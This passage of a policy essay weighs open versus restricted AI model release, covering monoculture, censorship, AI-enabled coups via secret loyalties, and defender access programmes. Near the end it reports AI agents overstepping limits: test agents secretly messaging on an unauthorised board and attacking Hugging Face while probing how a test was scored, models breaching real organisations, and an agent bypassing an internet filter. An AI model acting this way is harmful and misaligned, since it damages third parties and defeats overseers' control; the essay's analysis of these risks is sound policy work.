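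A more recent test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found a similar pattern. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the 15 had each been right 80% of the time and had made independent mistakes, the majority would have been right on more than 99%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models share confident mistakes, but the comparison covered only 46 questions and the statistical evidence is weak. None of these studies measured whether models share security flaws that an attacker could exploit.

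Monoculture would be dangerous even if one company had foreseen every use that people would find for its model. Open release would not necessarily remove the danger, since downloads are heavily concentrated in a few models and the 349 models with so many shared errors were all open. Organisations can train their own copies of an open model differently. But Kim and colleagues found that models with the same underlying design shared more errors than others, so altered copies of one model would probably protect people less than models with separate origins.

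### Shutting out, censoring and steering users

Whoever hosts a model can close accounts, refuse topics and change answers. In June 2026, users of Claude Fable 5 faced a hidden limit on some answers and also lost access completely. Howard worries more about a secret model that handles most of what people read and write. He writes that whoever controls it "can shape what people believe, how people act", and can censor whatever they like.

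Steering could work without being noticed. Suppose a country has 20 million voters, half of them ask the same AI model about an election, and slanted answers switch the votes of 1% of those who ask. That would move 100,000 votes from one candidate to the other, changing the gap between them by 200,000 votes, or one percentage point. No single conversation would look suspicious. Researchers could look for a slant by sending identical questions from many accounts, but this would fail if the developer tailored its answers to each user.

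Government control has a similar danger. Howard warns that a licensing board deciding who may build frontier models could become "the most powerful group in the world". People who want power would have good reason to seek jobs there or to get the board to favour their company.

The danger depends on how many people rely on one model and how hard it is for them to leave, not on how good dispersed users are at finding new uses. Open weights protect people who switch to their own copy, but do little for someone who keeps using the assistant that came with their phone. They also let researchers examine a model without the developer knowing which questions are tests.

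### Seizing political power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe the most extreme danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*. People who take power illegally normally need help from soldiers, police and officials, many of whom may refuse. If AI systems could do those jobs, a very small group or even one person might stage a coup, including in an established democracy. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar see three main ways in which AI could make this easier:

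- Political or military leaders replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- The leaders of an AI project secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that pass every security test and that the army then adopts.
- Senior people in a company or government keep superhuman abilities in weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking to themselves, and build up their power until they can take over.

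All three assume AI more capable than people across a wide range of work, so the argument is about what may become possible rather than what has happened. Hadshar has since also warned about slower changes, such as growing economic inequality and a public that finds it harder to understand what is going on.

The danger of a coup doesn't depend on the premises about creativity. A small group that was unusually good at foreseeing uses for the models would probably be more dangerous, because it would need less help.

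Open release would remove only some of the danger. It would end exclusive access to a model's abilities, but citizens with downloaded copies would still face an army with far more computers and all the weapons. Published weights might make a secret loyalty easier to find, but an army would probably use a private version. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, sharing frontier systems among several groups and having governments buy critical systems from independent suppliers, none of which requires making the weights public.

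### The race Howard expects

Howard thinks that restricting the models would start a struggle to obtain them. If only a few companies have unrestricted access to the most powerful technology in the world, nobody else can compete with them, so everyone who cares about money or power will want the weights. Because the weights are just numbers and easy to copy, some people will use bribery, blackmail or theft to get them. Others will try to gain control of the companies or government departments that hold the models. Organisations with enough money will train their own. In 2023 he estimated that this would cost about $100 million, which he thought any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford.

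If the most powerful AI models were concentrated in a few hands, criminals, governments and big companies would have them, while ordinary people would have only what a restricted service allowed. Howard expects such a large difference in power to lead to violence or to the subjection of whole societies.

Parts of this account conflict. If weights are so easy to steal and pass on, a few companies can't keep control of them for long, and restriction is more futile than dangerous. Howard's argument works only if the weights reach the rich and ruthless but not everyone else. That could happen, because a thief with a valuable model has reasons not to share it. But he also imagines hackers distributing the weights on hidden websites, where many people could get them.

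Training a frontier model may become too expensive for most would-be competitors. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, contrasts the small, cheap computers of the 1970s with AI systems, which are becoming bigger and more expensive and need ever larger data centres. Rising costs make an ordinary large company less likely to build its own frontier model, but they also make stealing one more attractive.

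The alleged copying of Fable 5's outputs is a partial example of Howard's race. If American officials are right, Moonshot gained much of a closed model's ability without obtaining its weights. Moonshot then published its own weights, so the race ended with more people having access, which Howard did not predict. Publishing frontier weights would remove the reason to steal them, but people would still compete for computing power, which determines how many copies someone can run.

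### Whether AI that improves AI widens the lead

Howard gives another reason to expect concentration to increase. Companies can use AI to improve training data, chips and methods, and those with full access to the best models can do this faster than anyone else. The resulting models then help them build even better ones. A company with many users also collects more data, which improves its products and attracts more users.

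A feedback loop of this kind can make a lead matter more without making it longer. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every 12 months and a rival is four months behind. The leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(4/12), or about 1.26. If AI cuts the doubling time to four months, the same lag puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2. With a doubling time of two months, the factor is 4. The rival stays four months behind as long as it gets equally good AI helpers four months later, but the lag grows if the leader has something the rival never gets, such as much more computing power.

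The laboratories' own figures suggest that the process has begun. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) claims that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026. In September Anthropic added that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The company points out that its own models made these ratings, and humans still supervised the work Claude led.

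Even if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74), assuming people did the rest at their old speed. At 90%, it would go ten times as fast. The remaining human work limits progress much less as Claude's share grows, so a modest effect in 2026 is weak evidence of what would follow if that share kept rising.

OpenAI makes a similarly limited claim in *Research acceleration* (2026). It says it has built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to work on. Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues independently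 tested Claude agents on the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

The average lag of open-weight models has hardly changed since October 2025, whereas one would expect it to grow steadily if automated research were already widening the lead. The best score on Epoch AI's index has also risen at a fairly steady rate, about 14 points a year since September 2024. Neither measure shows a leader pulling away, but both cover only models that outsiders can test. A company's private lead can be longer, as OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model illustrates.

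Howard returned to the subject in a June 2026 thread quoted by Willison (2026). He proposed that the laboratory with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could use it that way. He argued that the frontier would then by definition stop advancing. This doesn't follow, because a rival could use the best model to build a better one. The rule would still narrow the leader's advantage, which was Howard's other aim. He added that he didn't personally want to slow AI down, and was addressing companies that claim they do.

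### What open weights leave in the same hands

Widder, Whittaker and West (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, argue that publishing a model's weights does not greatly reduce the power of large technology companies. They examined who controls the resources needed to build and run a large AI system. Weights are only one of these resources, and small organisations still cannot obtain most of the others.

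Computing power is the clearest example. Even non-profit developers usually rent machines from large technology companies. Most AI training depends on CUDA, software owned by the chipmaker Nvidia that works only on Nvidia's chips. Running a popular model can also cost more than training it. Widder and colleagues cite what they call an armchair estimate that running ChatGPT for a week took more computing than training its underlying model. Someone who downloads a model for free still has to pay for that kind of computing if the product succeeds.

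Good training data is also expensive to produce. Anyone can download a large collection of web pages, but somebody has to filter, combine and label them. The developer who does this makes what Widder and colleagues call "editorial" decisions about how the model will behave. People who download the finished model inherit those decisions and can only partly change them.

Free tools can also strengthen the companies that give them away. Meta and Google created the two main sets of programming tools for AI. Work that outside researchers do with these tools fits easily into the companies' own products, and Google's tools work especially well with the computing services it sells. Widder and colleagues conclude that a level playing field requires much more than openness, though they accept that open models make some independent checks possible and let others build on existing work.

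A supporter of open release can accept most of this and reply that users still gain a way to leave their supplier. Suppose a company pays $1 million a year for a hosted model. Switching to an open one would cost $300,000 once, plus $100,000 a year in lower quality. Over three years, that comes to $600,000, or $200,000 a year, so the supplier can raise its price by about 20% before the customer would do better to leave. With no alternative, the supplier could keep raising the price until the model was no longer worth using.

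A customer who leaves a model's developer by switching to an open-weight model may still end up renting chips from a large company. But that company usually has less influence over the model's answers than the company that trained it. Open weights therefore protect users fairly well against bad terms and censorship by a developer, but much less against anyone who controls most of the computing power.

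### Whether a few developers are easier to oversee

Defenders of licensing think that people could be safer with few developers. Suppose that a proper inspection takes 20 specialists a full year, and that a country has 200 such specialists. They can thoroughly inspect ten developers a year, but not 500. A regulator can also order ten companies to report accidents, protect their weights from thieves and withdraw a dangerous model, but if people had been able to download the model, it could not find everyone who had a copy.

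Howard accused Anderljung and colleagues of failing to address the imbalance of power that licensing would create. Their white paper does list the centralisation of power, abuse by governments and industry capture of the regulator among the possible bad effects. They recommend strong powers against companies that abuse their dominance, public support for wide access to low-risk systems, and advice from universities and civil society. One of the paper's lead authors later made this point in an online discussion about Howard's essay, but accepted that they should have written more about centralisation.

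Under the white paper's proposal, many models would also face no extra limits on release, provided tests showed they were extremely unlikely to pose a severe risk. For riskier models, Anderljung and colleagues want outside experts to have enough access, money and time for serious tests, because superficial ones can create false confidence. They recognise that the proposal makes most sense while training requires vast resources. If millions of people could train such models, they think it might be better to regulate uses and build defences, which is much closer to Howard's view.

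The deepest disagreement is over what AI resembles. At a seminar, the white paper's authors asked Howard whether he would still want to publish a model if it turned out to be more like an atomic bomb than like the right to vote. According to the lead author, he answered that AI is not like an atomic bomb. He may be right, but his answer leaves open what to do if a model does turn out to be like one.

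Howard's strongest reply to the case for oversight is that a developer with private weights knows far more about its model than any regulator. A regulator with only a few companies to watch also depends on those companies for information and expert staff. An arrangement that lets a government easily supervise the strongest models would also let a bad government easily take them over. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want both more oversight of AI companies and limits on what governments may do with the technology.

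### The break-ins of 2026

A series of accidents in 2026 tested the claim that a few careful companies can keep powerful models under control. The most serious was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that during a test of hacking ability, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed were isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

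The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI had found that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates that finding to 20 July.

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models, one of them internal, broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The tests dated back to April, and Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July.

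These incidents are strong evidence that restricting models to a few expert companies is not enough to make them safe. The harm came from tests the companies ran themselves, not from public misuse or stolen weights, and the companies' expertise and good intentions did not prevent it.

But the incidents don't show that wide release would have been safer. If thousands of organisations had been running the same models, some would probably have set up their tests even more carelessly. Having few developers also made it easier to respond, since nobody could have paused every copy of a model that had been widely downloaded. After an agent in a training run got past an internet filter on 20 September, OpenAI stopped the run and announced a pause in other work that let its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses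 internet curbs* (2026).

The incidents give some support to the argument about defence. Hugging Face had to protect itself against a model it had no access to, and it used an open-weight model to investigate. Outsiders with more access before the tests might have warned OpenAI that agents could escape, though nobody knows whether they would have.

### One holder or several rivals

"A few hands" can mean one company that nobody can match or five that compete. *All Watched Over* argues that nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence, whether a government, a safety-conscious laboratory or an AI system with good values. It attributes the survival of American democracy to checks and balances rather than to the virtue of presidents. Several competing companies could provide some checks on one another's power without publishing their models' weights.

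| Danger | One holder | Several closed rivals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrepaired weaknesses | One company's staff do the searching | Each company tests its own models, and can try its rivals' through ordinary accounts |
| A shared flaw | Everyone depends on the same model | The damage is smaller if the models fail in different ways |
| Exclusion and steering | Users have nowhere else to go | Users can switch, unless the rivals adopt the same rules or obey the same government |
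| Seizure of power | Nobody else has comparable systems | Others may be able to resist, but more people are in a position to try |

Having more rivals with the strongest models does not always make a seizure of power less likely. Suppose each holder of these models has a 1% chance of attempting one, and a single holder with no rivals would succeed 80% of the time. The risk with one holder is then 0.8%. With five holders, the chance of at least one attempt is about 4.9%. If the other four can stop 95% of attempts, the risk falls to about 0.25%. If they can stop only 70%, it rises to about 1.5%, nearly twice the risk with one holder.

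Whether rivals can stop an attempt depends on how close they are in capability. While capability doubles once a year, a rival four months behind the leader is close. If automated research cut the doubling time to two months, the leader would be four times as capable as that rival, even though five companies might still be selling frontier models.

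## Arrangements between exclusive control and open release

Several arrangements fall between keeping a powerful model private and publishing its weights. Structured access lets people use a model without being able to copy it. Anthropic and OpenAI both used a narrow form of it in 2026 for their best hacking models. Other proposals are to delay publishing weights, fund a public research institution, train models on computers belonging to many owners, and bar the leading laboratory from using its own best model for research.

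Each of these arrangements can be judged by how much it lets people discover new uses, how much it limits harmful use, and who it leaves in control. Restricted release to defenders has the longest track record.

### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it said could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company gave access to selected organisations instead of putting the model on sale. These were eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use.

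Anthropic's staff had already used the model to find thousands of serious software flaws. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Central search did well here, as in mathematics, because a computer can check the results, in this case whether an attack works.

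In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, to Project Glasswing. It chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model to India* repeats a Financial Times list that includes Samsung, NATO, the payments network Swift and the owner of the New York Stock Exchange.

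This is a sensible rule for limiting damage, and it protects some people who never get access. A small hospital, for example, is safer if the company that makes its software repairs a flaw. But the rule selects organisations by how much they have to lose rather than how likely they are to notice something new. It also left out anyone whose use for Mythos was unrelated to security, although Anthropic described the model as general-purpose.

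That second loss did not last long. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) describes it as the most powerful model the company had made for wider use. A lawyer or a chemist could then try a Mythos-class model on their own work, until the American government's order interrupted access three days later. Fable's safeguards still blocked most security work.

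### From one list to three tiers

Anthropic widened defenders' access in stages. In August it let security companies build Mythos 5 into their products and set up a $35 million fund to cover free use by open-source software maintainers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). On 6 October it merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams less restricted versions of weaker models.

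Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the three tiers of Anthropic's new programme and a test of each tier's safeguards. In the test, Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten simulated multi-stage attacks.

| Access | Who can get it | What happened in 50 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary account | Anyone | All blocked at the first request |
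| Defense | Security teams, small security firms, open-source maintainers, researchers who have reported flaws before | 46 blocked at some point, 4 succeeded |
| Red Team | Organisations that test systems with the owners' permission | None blocked, 34 succeeded |
| Specialized | A few organisations that test power grids, flight systems and the like | Not tested separately |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeds in 67.6% of attempts without any safeguards, practically the same as the Red Team tier's 68%. On this test, then, the software would not stop a dishonest member of that tier, and preventing misuse would depend entirely on how well Anthropic had vetted and monitored its customers. The ordinary safeguards look strong, but the model was simply attempting the tasks. Someone determined to get round the safeguards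 would try harder, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable in June.

The three tiers also changed who controls access. Anthropic and the American government jointly review each applicant for Specialized access, including applicants from other countries. Existing Glasswing members moved into that tier without a new review for the models they already used.

### Many flaws found, few repaired

The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May, according to Anthropic's first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. A partner bank used Mythos to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

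By July the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws, and by October Anthropic had found another 5,500 in open-source software. Over 33,000 of the total were serious. Nobody outside the programme has checked these numbers. They come from 33 survey reports, though not all partners supplied one, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

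Repairs have been much slower. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that just over 9,300 patches had been released by October, about 7% of the flaws found. Some patches may have gone uncounted, but repairs were already lagging in May, when open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code did better. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used a weaker model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

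Anthropic (2026) lowered several of its open-source totals in November after discovering that many of the reported flaws were duplicates of its other findings. Copies of one model evidently find some of the same flaws even when they search a very large amount of code.

Anthropic at first bound the partners to confidentiality but relaxed the requirement in May, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. Other companies could then learn from what the partners had found.

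Anthropic (2026) conceded on 8 October that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It started offering open-source projects regular free scans and sending engineers to organisations that run power grids and water systems.

### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI's Daybreak has been open to a wider range of people. Both individuals and organisations can apply if they do authorised security work (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). OpenAI checks their identity, monitors what they do and requires legal assurances. Members of the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, use general models with fewer safeguards. Members of the higher tier, Daybreak Red, can use models trained specifically for security research.

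In OpenAI's own test, the specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber carried out 95% of requests for advanced hacking work. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out 1.5% for ordinary customers and 2% for members of the Daybreak Blue tier. Blue membership helped with tasks such as analysing malicious software, but it barely changed how often the model carried out the requests that OpenAI considered most sensitive.

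According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), OpenAI launched these tiers in August, days after delaying its next general model, GPT-6 Astra, because of the hacking abilities it showed in safety tests. In September, OpenAI began releasing a version of Astra to customers that refuses advanced hacking requests. In November, it announced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a separate security model, and offered it first to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT‑6 Cyber beats Astra at most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse.

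Splitting the product in this way wastes less than withholding a general model, because a nurse or a builder can still look for uses of Astra while OpenAI reserves its best hacking tool for people it has vetted. This approach would not work if OpenAI released Astra's weights, because anyone who downloaded them could try to remove the model's refusals.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox and 948 possible flaws in the kernel, or core, of Linux. The Linux search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per possible flaw. News reports differ on whether developers have installed patches for all of them or OpenAI has only prepared the patches.

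For smaller open-source projects, OpenAI pairs its models with human experts who check the findings and write the fixes. OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists 1,885 issues in 65 projects, 661 patches, and 458 patches that maintainers accepted. Maintainers thus accepted about one patch for every four issues, compared with one patch for every 14 flaws in Anthropic's totals. The two ratios are not strictly comparable because OpenAI counts issues it has not yet confirmed. Still, giving maintainers a tested fix when reporting a flaw probably helps. OpenAI has since automated more of this work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes a tool in which agents trace a flaw through a program and propose a fix for engineers to review.

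European agencies have also used the programme. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a review in which the European Union's cyber agency and emergency response team used models from OpenAI and others to examine 27 software projects. Software maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws found and confirmed 95% of them.

Max Justicz, who runs technology at a robotics start-up and looks for software flaws as a hobby, had years earlier found one in software that the Ubuntu operating system relies on. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that Justicz joined Daybreak Blue, pointed GPT-5.6 Sol at the same code and asked it to find bugs at least as bad as the old one. Two hours later he had a flaw that could have let attackers take over servers.

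Justicz knew where to look because of something he had done before, as premise 2 would lead us to expect. Anthropic's June rule would not have admitted him. But OpenAI admitted him on the basis of a photograph of his driving licence, which a criminal could also send. He also thinks OpenAI later made Daybreak Blue worse at finding flaws. If he is right, members of the programme depend on OpenAI's decisions much as Fable's users depended on Anthropic's.

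Neither programme has reached most of the people who need it. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, and in September it promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools.

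### Why a head start has to be used quickly

Restricted release gives defenders a period in which they have a strong model and most attackers do not. The period ends when somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model, because attackers can then use it without permission. In June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. In July, the British estimate was that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Kimi K3 was still well below the best closed models that month, so the period had not yet ended.

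Finding flaws faster does not help once repairs are the bottleneck. Suppose a company's software contains 1,000 serious flaws that the new model can find, and the company can repair 100 a month. If it starts repairs immediately, 400 flaws remain after a six-month head start. If it spends the first three months only listing flaws, 700 remain. A model that finds all 1,000 on the first day leaves the company no better off than one that finds 100 a month. If the company can double its rate of repair, it can repair all 1,000 in five months.

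A patch also protects only the people who install it, and once it is published, attackers can use it to find the flaw. By convention, researchers give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. If the head start lasts 120 days and a maker needs the full 90, any flaw found after the first 30 days will still be open when attackers get a comparable model. Attackers also have a reason to steal a long list of known but unrepaired flaws.

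Organisations that get access late have less time to use it before a comparable model is openly available. If an open-weight equivalent appeared in February 2027, Glasswing's first partners would have had ten months, and a company admitted in October only four. This favours admitting defenders quickly, but access is harder to guard when more organisations have it. If each member has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an attacker use its account, the chance of at least one lapse is about 5% with 50 members, 18% with 200 and more than 99% with 5,000. A developer can close a stolen account, though, so such a lapse does far less damage than a leak of the weights.

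In biology, where defences take years to build, a head start of a few months is worth much less.

### Publishing weights some months late

A developer could also sell hosted access to its best model and publish the weights later, after a fixed delay or once the model is no longer among the strongest. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. It published a small version in February, larger ones over the following months and the full model in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students had already published a replica of the full model in August.

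Delaying a model's open release protects people only until someone else openly releases an equally capable one. If a developer waits 12 months but a rival releases a comparable open model after four, the last eight months of waiting do almost nothing to limit harm. By the same reasoning, releasing a model no more capable than existing open ones adds very little risk.

Delaying the release of a model's weights makes dispersed users start later but does not shut them out permanently. If someone finds a use that requires the weights and is worth $10 million a year, a 12-month delay costs $10 million once.

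Asawa and Gonzalez say in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that releasing only weaker open models "would avoid the safety problem" but would leave power just as concentrated. The first claim is too optimistic. Image models far weaker than any frontier model produced the deepfakes on Civitai, and Kimi K3 could sometimes complete a simulated attack on a company even though it was behind the best closed models. The danger depends on what a model can do, not on how far it is behind the frontier. A 12-month delay that is safe in one year may be reckless a few years later if year-old models can do serious damage by then.

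The second part seems right. The developer still has the best model, and it can break its promise to publish. A legal obligation, or a copy of the weights held by an independent body, would make the promise more believable.

### A publicly supported research commons

Late release leaves outsiders working with older models. To let them work at the frontier without joining a company, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, proposes a "research commons". It would bring together researchers from many institutions and give them large amounts of computing power, access to the best models, and engineering support. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it.

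Konwinski uses the internet as his example. Telephone and computer companies had good reason to make it a closed system, but engineers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee built it on open standards, and other people then created products on top of it without asking permission. Konwinski argues that this outcome depended on particular people's decisions, and that AI now needs similar ones. His comparison leaves out the difference in cost, since a new website could be cheap to build, while he himself puts the full cost of training a frontier model in the billions of dollars.

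He accepts that a commons would have less money than the largest laboratories, and hopes that scarcity will push researchers towards ideas the laboratories overlook. With $500 million, for example, a commons might train one model well behind the frontier, or run 50 experiments at $10 million each. The 50 experiments would probably contribute more to discovery, since companies already spend heavily on making large models larger, but they would do little to challenge the companies' control of the strongest models.

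Asawa and Gonzalez make a related proposal for non-profit institutions "between secrecy and unrestricted release". They point out that regulators and outside scientists examine the evidence for a medicine before it goes on sale, rather than relying on the manufacturer's word. They want trusted researchers to be able to study the inside of closed models under rules that the laboratories do not set, and governments to have technical advisers who don't work for the companies they regulate. They thank Konwinski for comments on their draft, so the two essays are not independent support for the idea.

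Neither essay settles who would run such an institution or what it would do with a dangerous model. If a commons trained a model as capable as Mythos and published the weights, the risks would be the same as if a company had done so. If it kept the weights private, its managers would have to decide which researchers could use them. That would make the managers gatekeepers too, although they might have to explain their decisions to the public and would have no product to protect. The proposals date from the summer of 2026, and there are no results yet to judge them by.

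### Training on many owners' computers

A commons would still need somebody to pay for a very large set of machines. Some researchers hope to avoid this by combining computers that belong to many different people. This is the only arrangement in this section aimed directly at the concentration of development, and its main obstacle is the slow connections between the computers.

During training, machines normally have to exchange updates after every small adjustment to the weights. Special cables make this fast in a data centre, but over the internet it is far too slow. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which would take nearly four and a half hours to send at one gigabit per second. If each adjustment needs only ten seconds of computing, the machines would spend almost all their time waiting for data.

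The usual remedy is to communicate less. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers described in 2023, each site makes hundreds of adjustments on its own before sharing the combined result. With 500 adjustments of ten seconds each, a site computes for 83 minutes between exchanges. If it also compresses what it sends to an eighth of the size, an exchange takes about 33 minutes, and the machines are busy about 70% of the time.

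Two problems of scale remain. The first is that, in the basic method, every site has to hold a complete copy of the model, along with the extra data that training requires. For a model the size of Kimi K3, each site would need several expensive servers, so the participants would be universities and companies rather than people with laptops. Sites can divide a model among themselves, but then they have to exchange information much more often. The second problem is cost. A $2 billion training run would need 20,000 participants if each contributed machine time worth $100,000.

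Actual projects have been much smaller. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used machines on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, which had 10 billion weights, a hundredth of the number in the example. None of the leading models of December 2026 came from a collaboration of this kind.

If training across many sites could produce the most powerful models, it would be very hard to combine with limits on harmful use. Each site with a complete copy of the model could keep it, and a government could not stop a training run by shutting down one data centre. A hostile participant might also send false results to damage the model or hide something in it. Control would still not be spread evenly, because someone has to choose the training data and write the program that everybody runs.

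### Howard's rule for the leading laboratory

In a June 2026 thread preserved by Willison (2026), Howard proposed barring the leading laboratory from using its best model for frontier research while allowing others to use it. This would leave the weights with that laboratory. He accused Anthropic of doing "the opposite of the safe path" by using its best model for such research while hindering others. He does not favour slowing AI self-improvement and would rather "open it up and democratize it as much as possible".

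Rivals could still push the frontier forward under this rule. If the leader's model scores 100 on some measure and a rival's scores 90, the rival could use the leader's model in its research to produce one that scores 105. The rival would then be barred from using its new model, but the former leader could use it. The two could carry on like this indefinitely. Progress would continue, though perhaps more slowly than under the present arrangement, because whoever is ahead has to work with weaker tools.

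The rule would do more to narrow the leader's advantage. It would also let outside researchers look for ways to use the model in AI research, the field that Anthropic's hidden limit affected.

Enforcement would be difficult. Different tests rank different models first, and a laboratory could avoid the top rank by keeping its strongest model private. An inspector would need to see inside the company to know which model its researchers were using. The rule would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it might increase the number of organisations able to build dangerous models by giving more of them help with frontier research. The leader would still run the service, so it could cut off its customers.

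### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Use discovery | Limits on harmful use | Who is in control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted release to defenders | Rapid in security, little elsewhere | Strong until a comparable open model appears, if vetting works | The developer, sometimes with a government |
| Delayed open release | Wide, but some searches start months late | Strong until the developer or a rival publishes | The developer at first, then anyone with the hardware |
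| Research commons | Good for experiments that companies neglect | Depends on whether it publishes dangerous models | Its managers and funders |
| Training on many owners' computers | Wide, but so far only with much smaller models | Very weak | The organisers, then everyone with a copy |
| Howard's rule | Wide, through hosted access | No new limits | The leading developer, with less of a research advantage |
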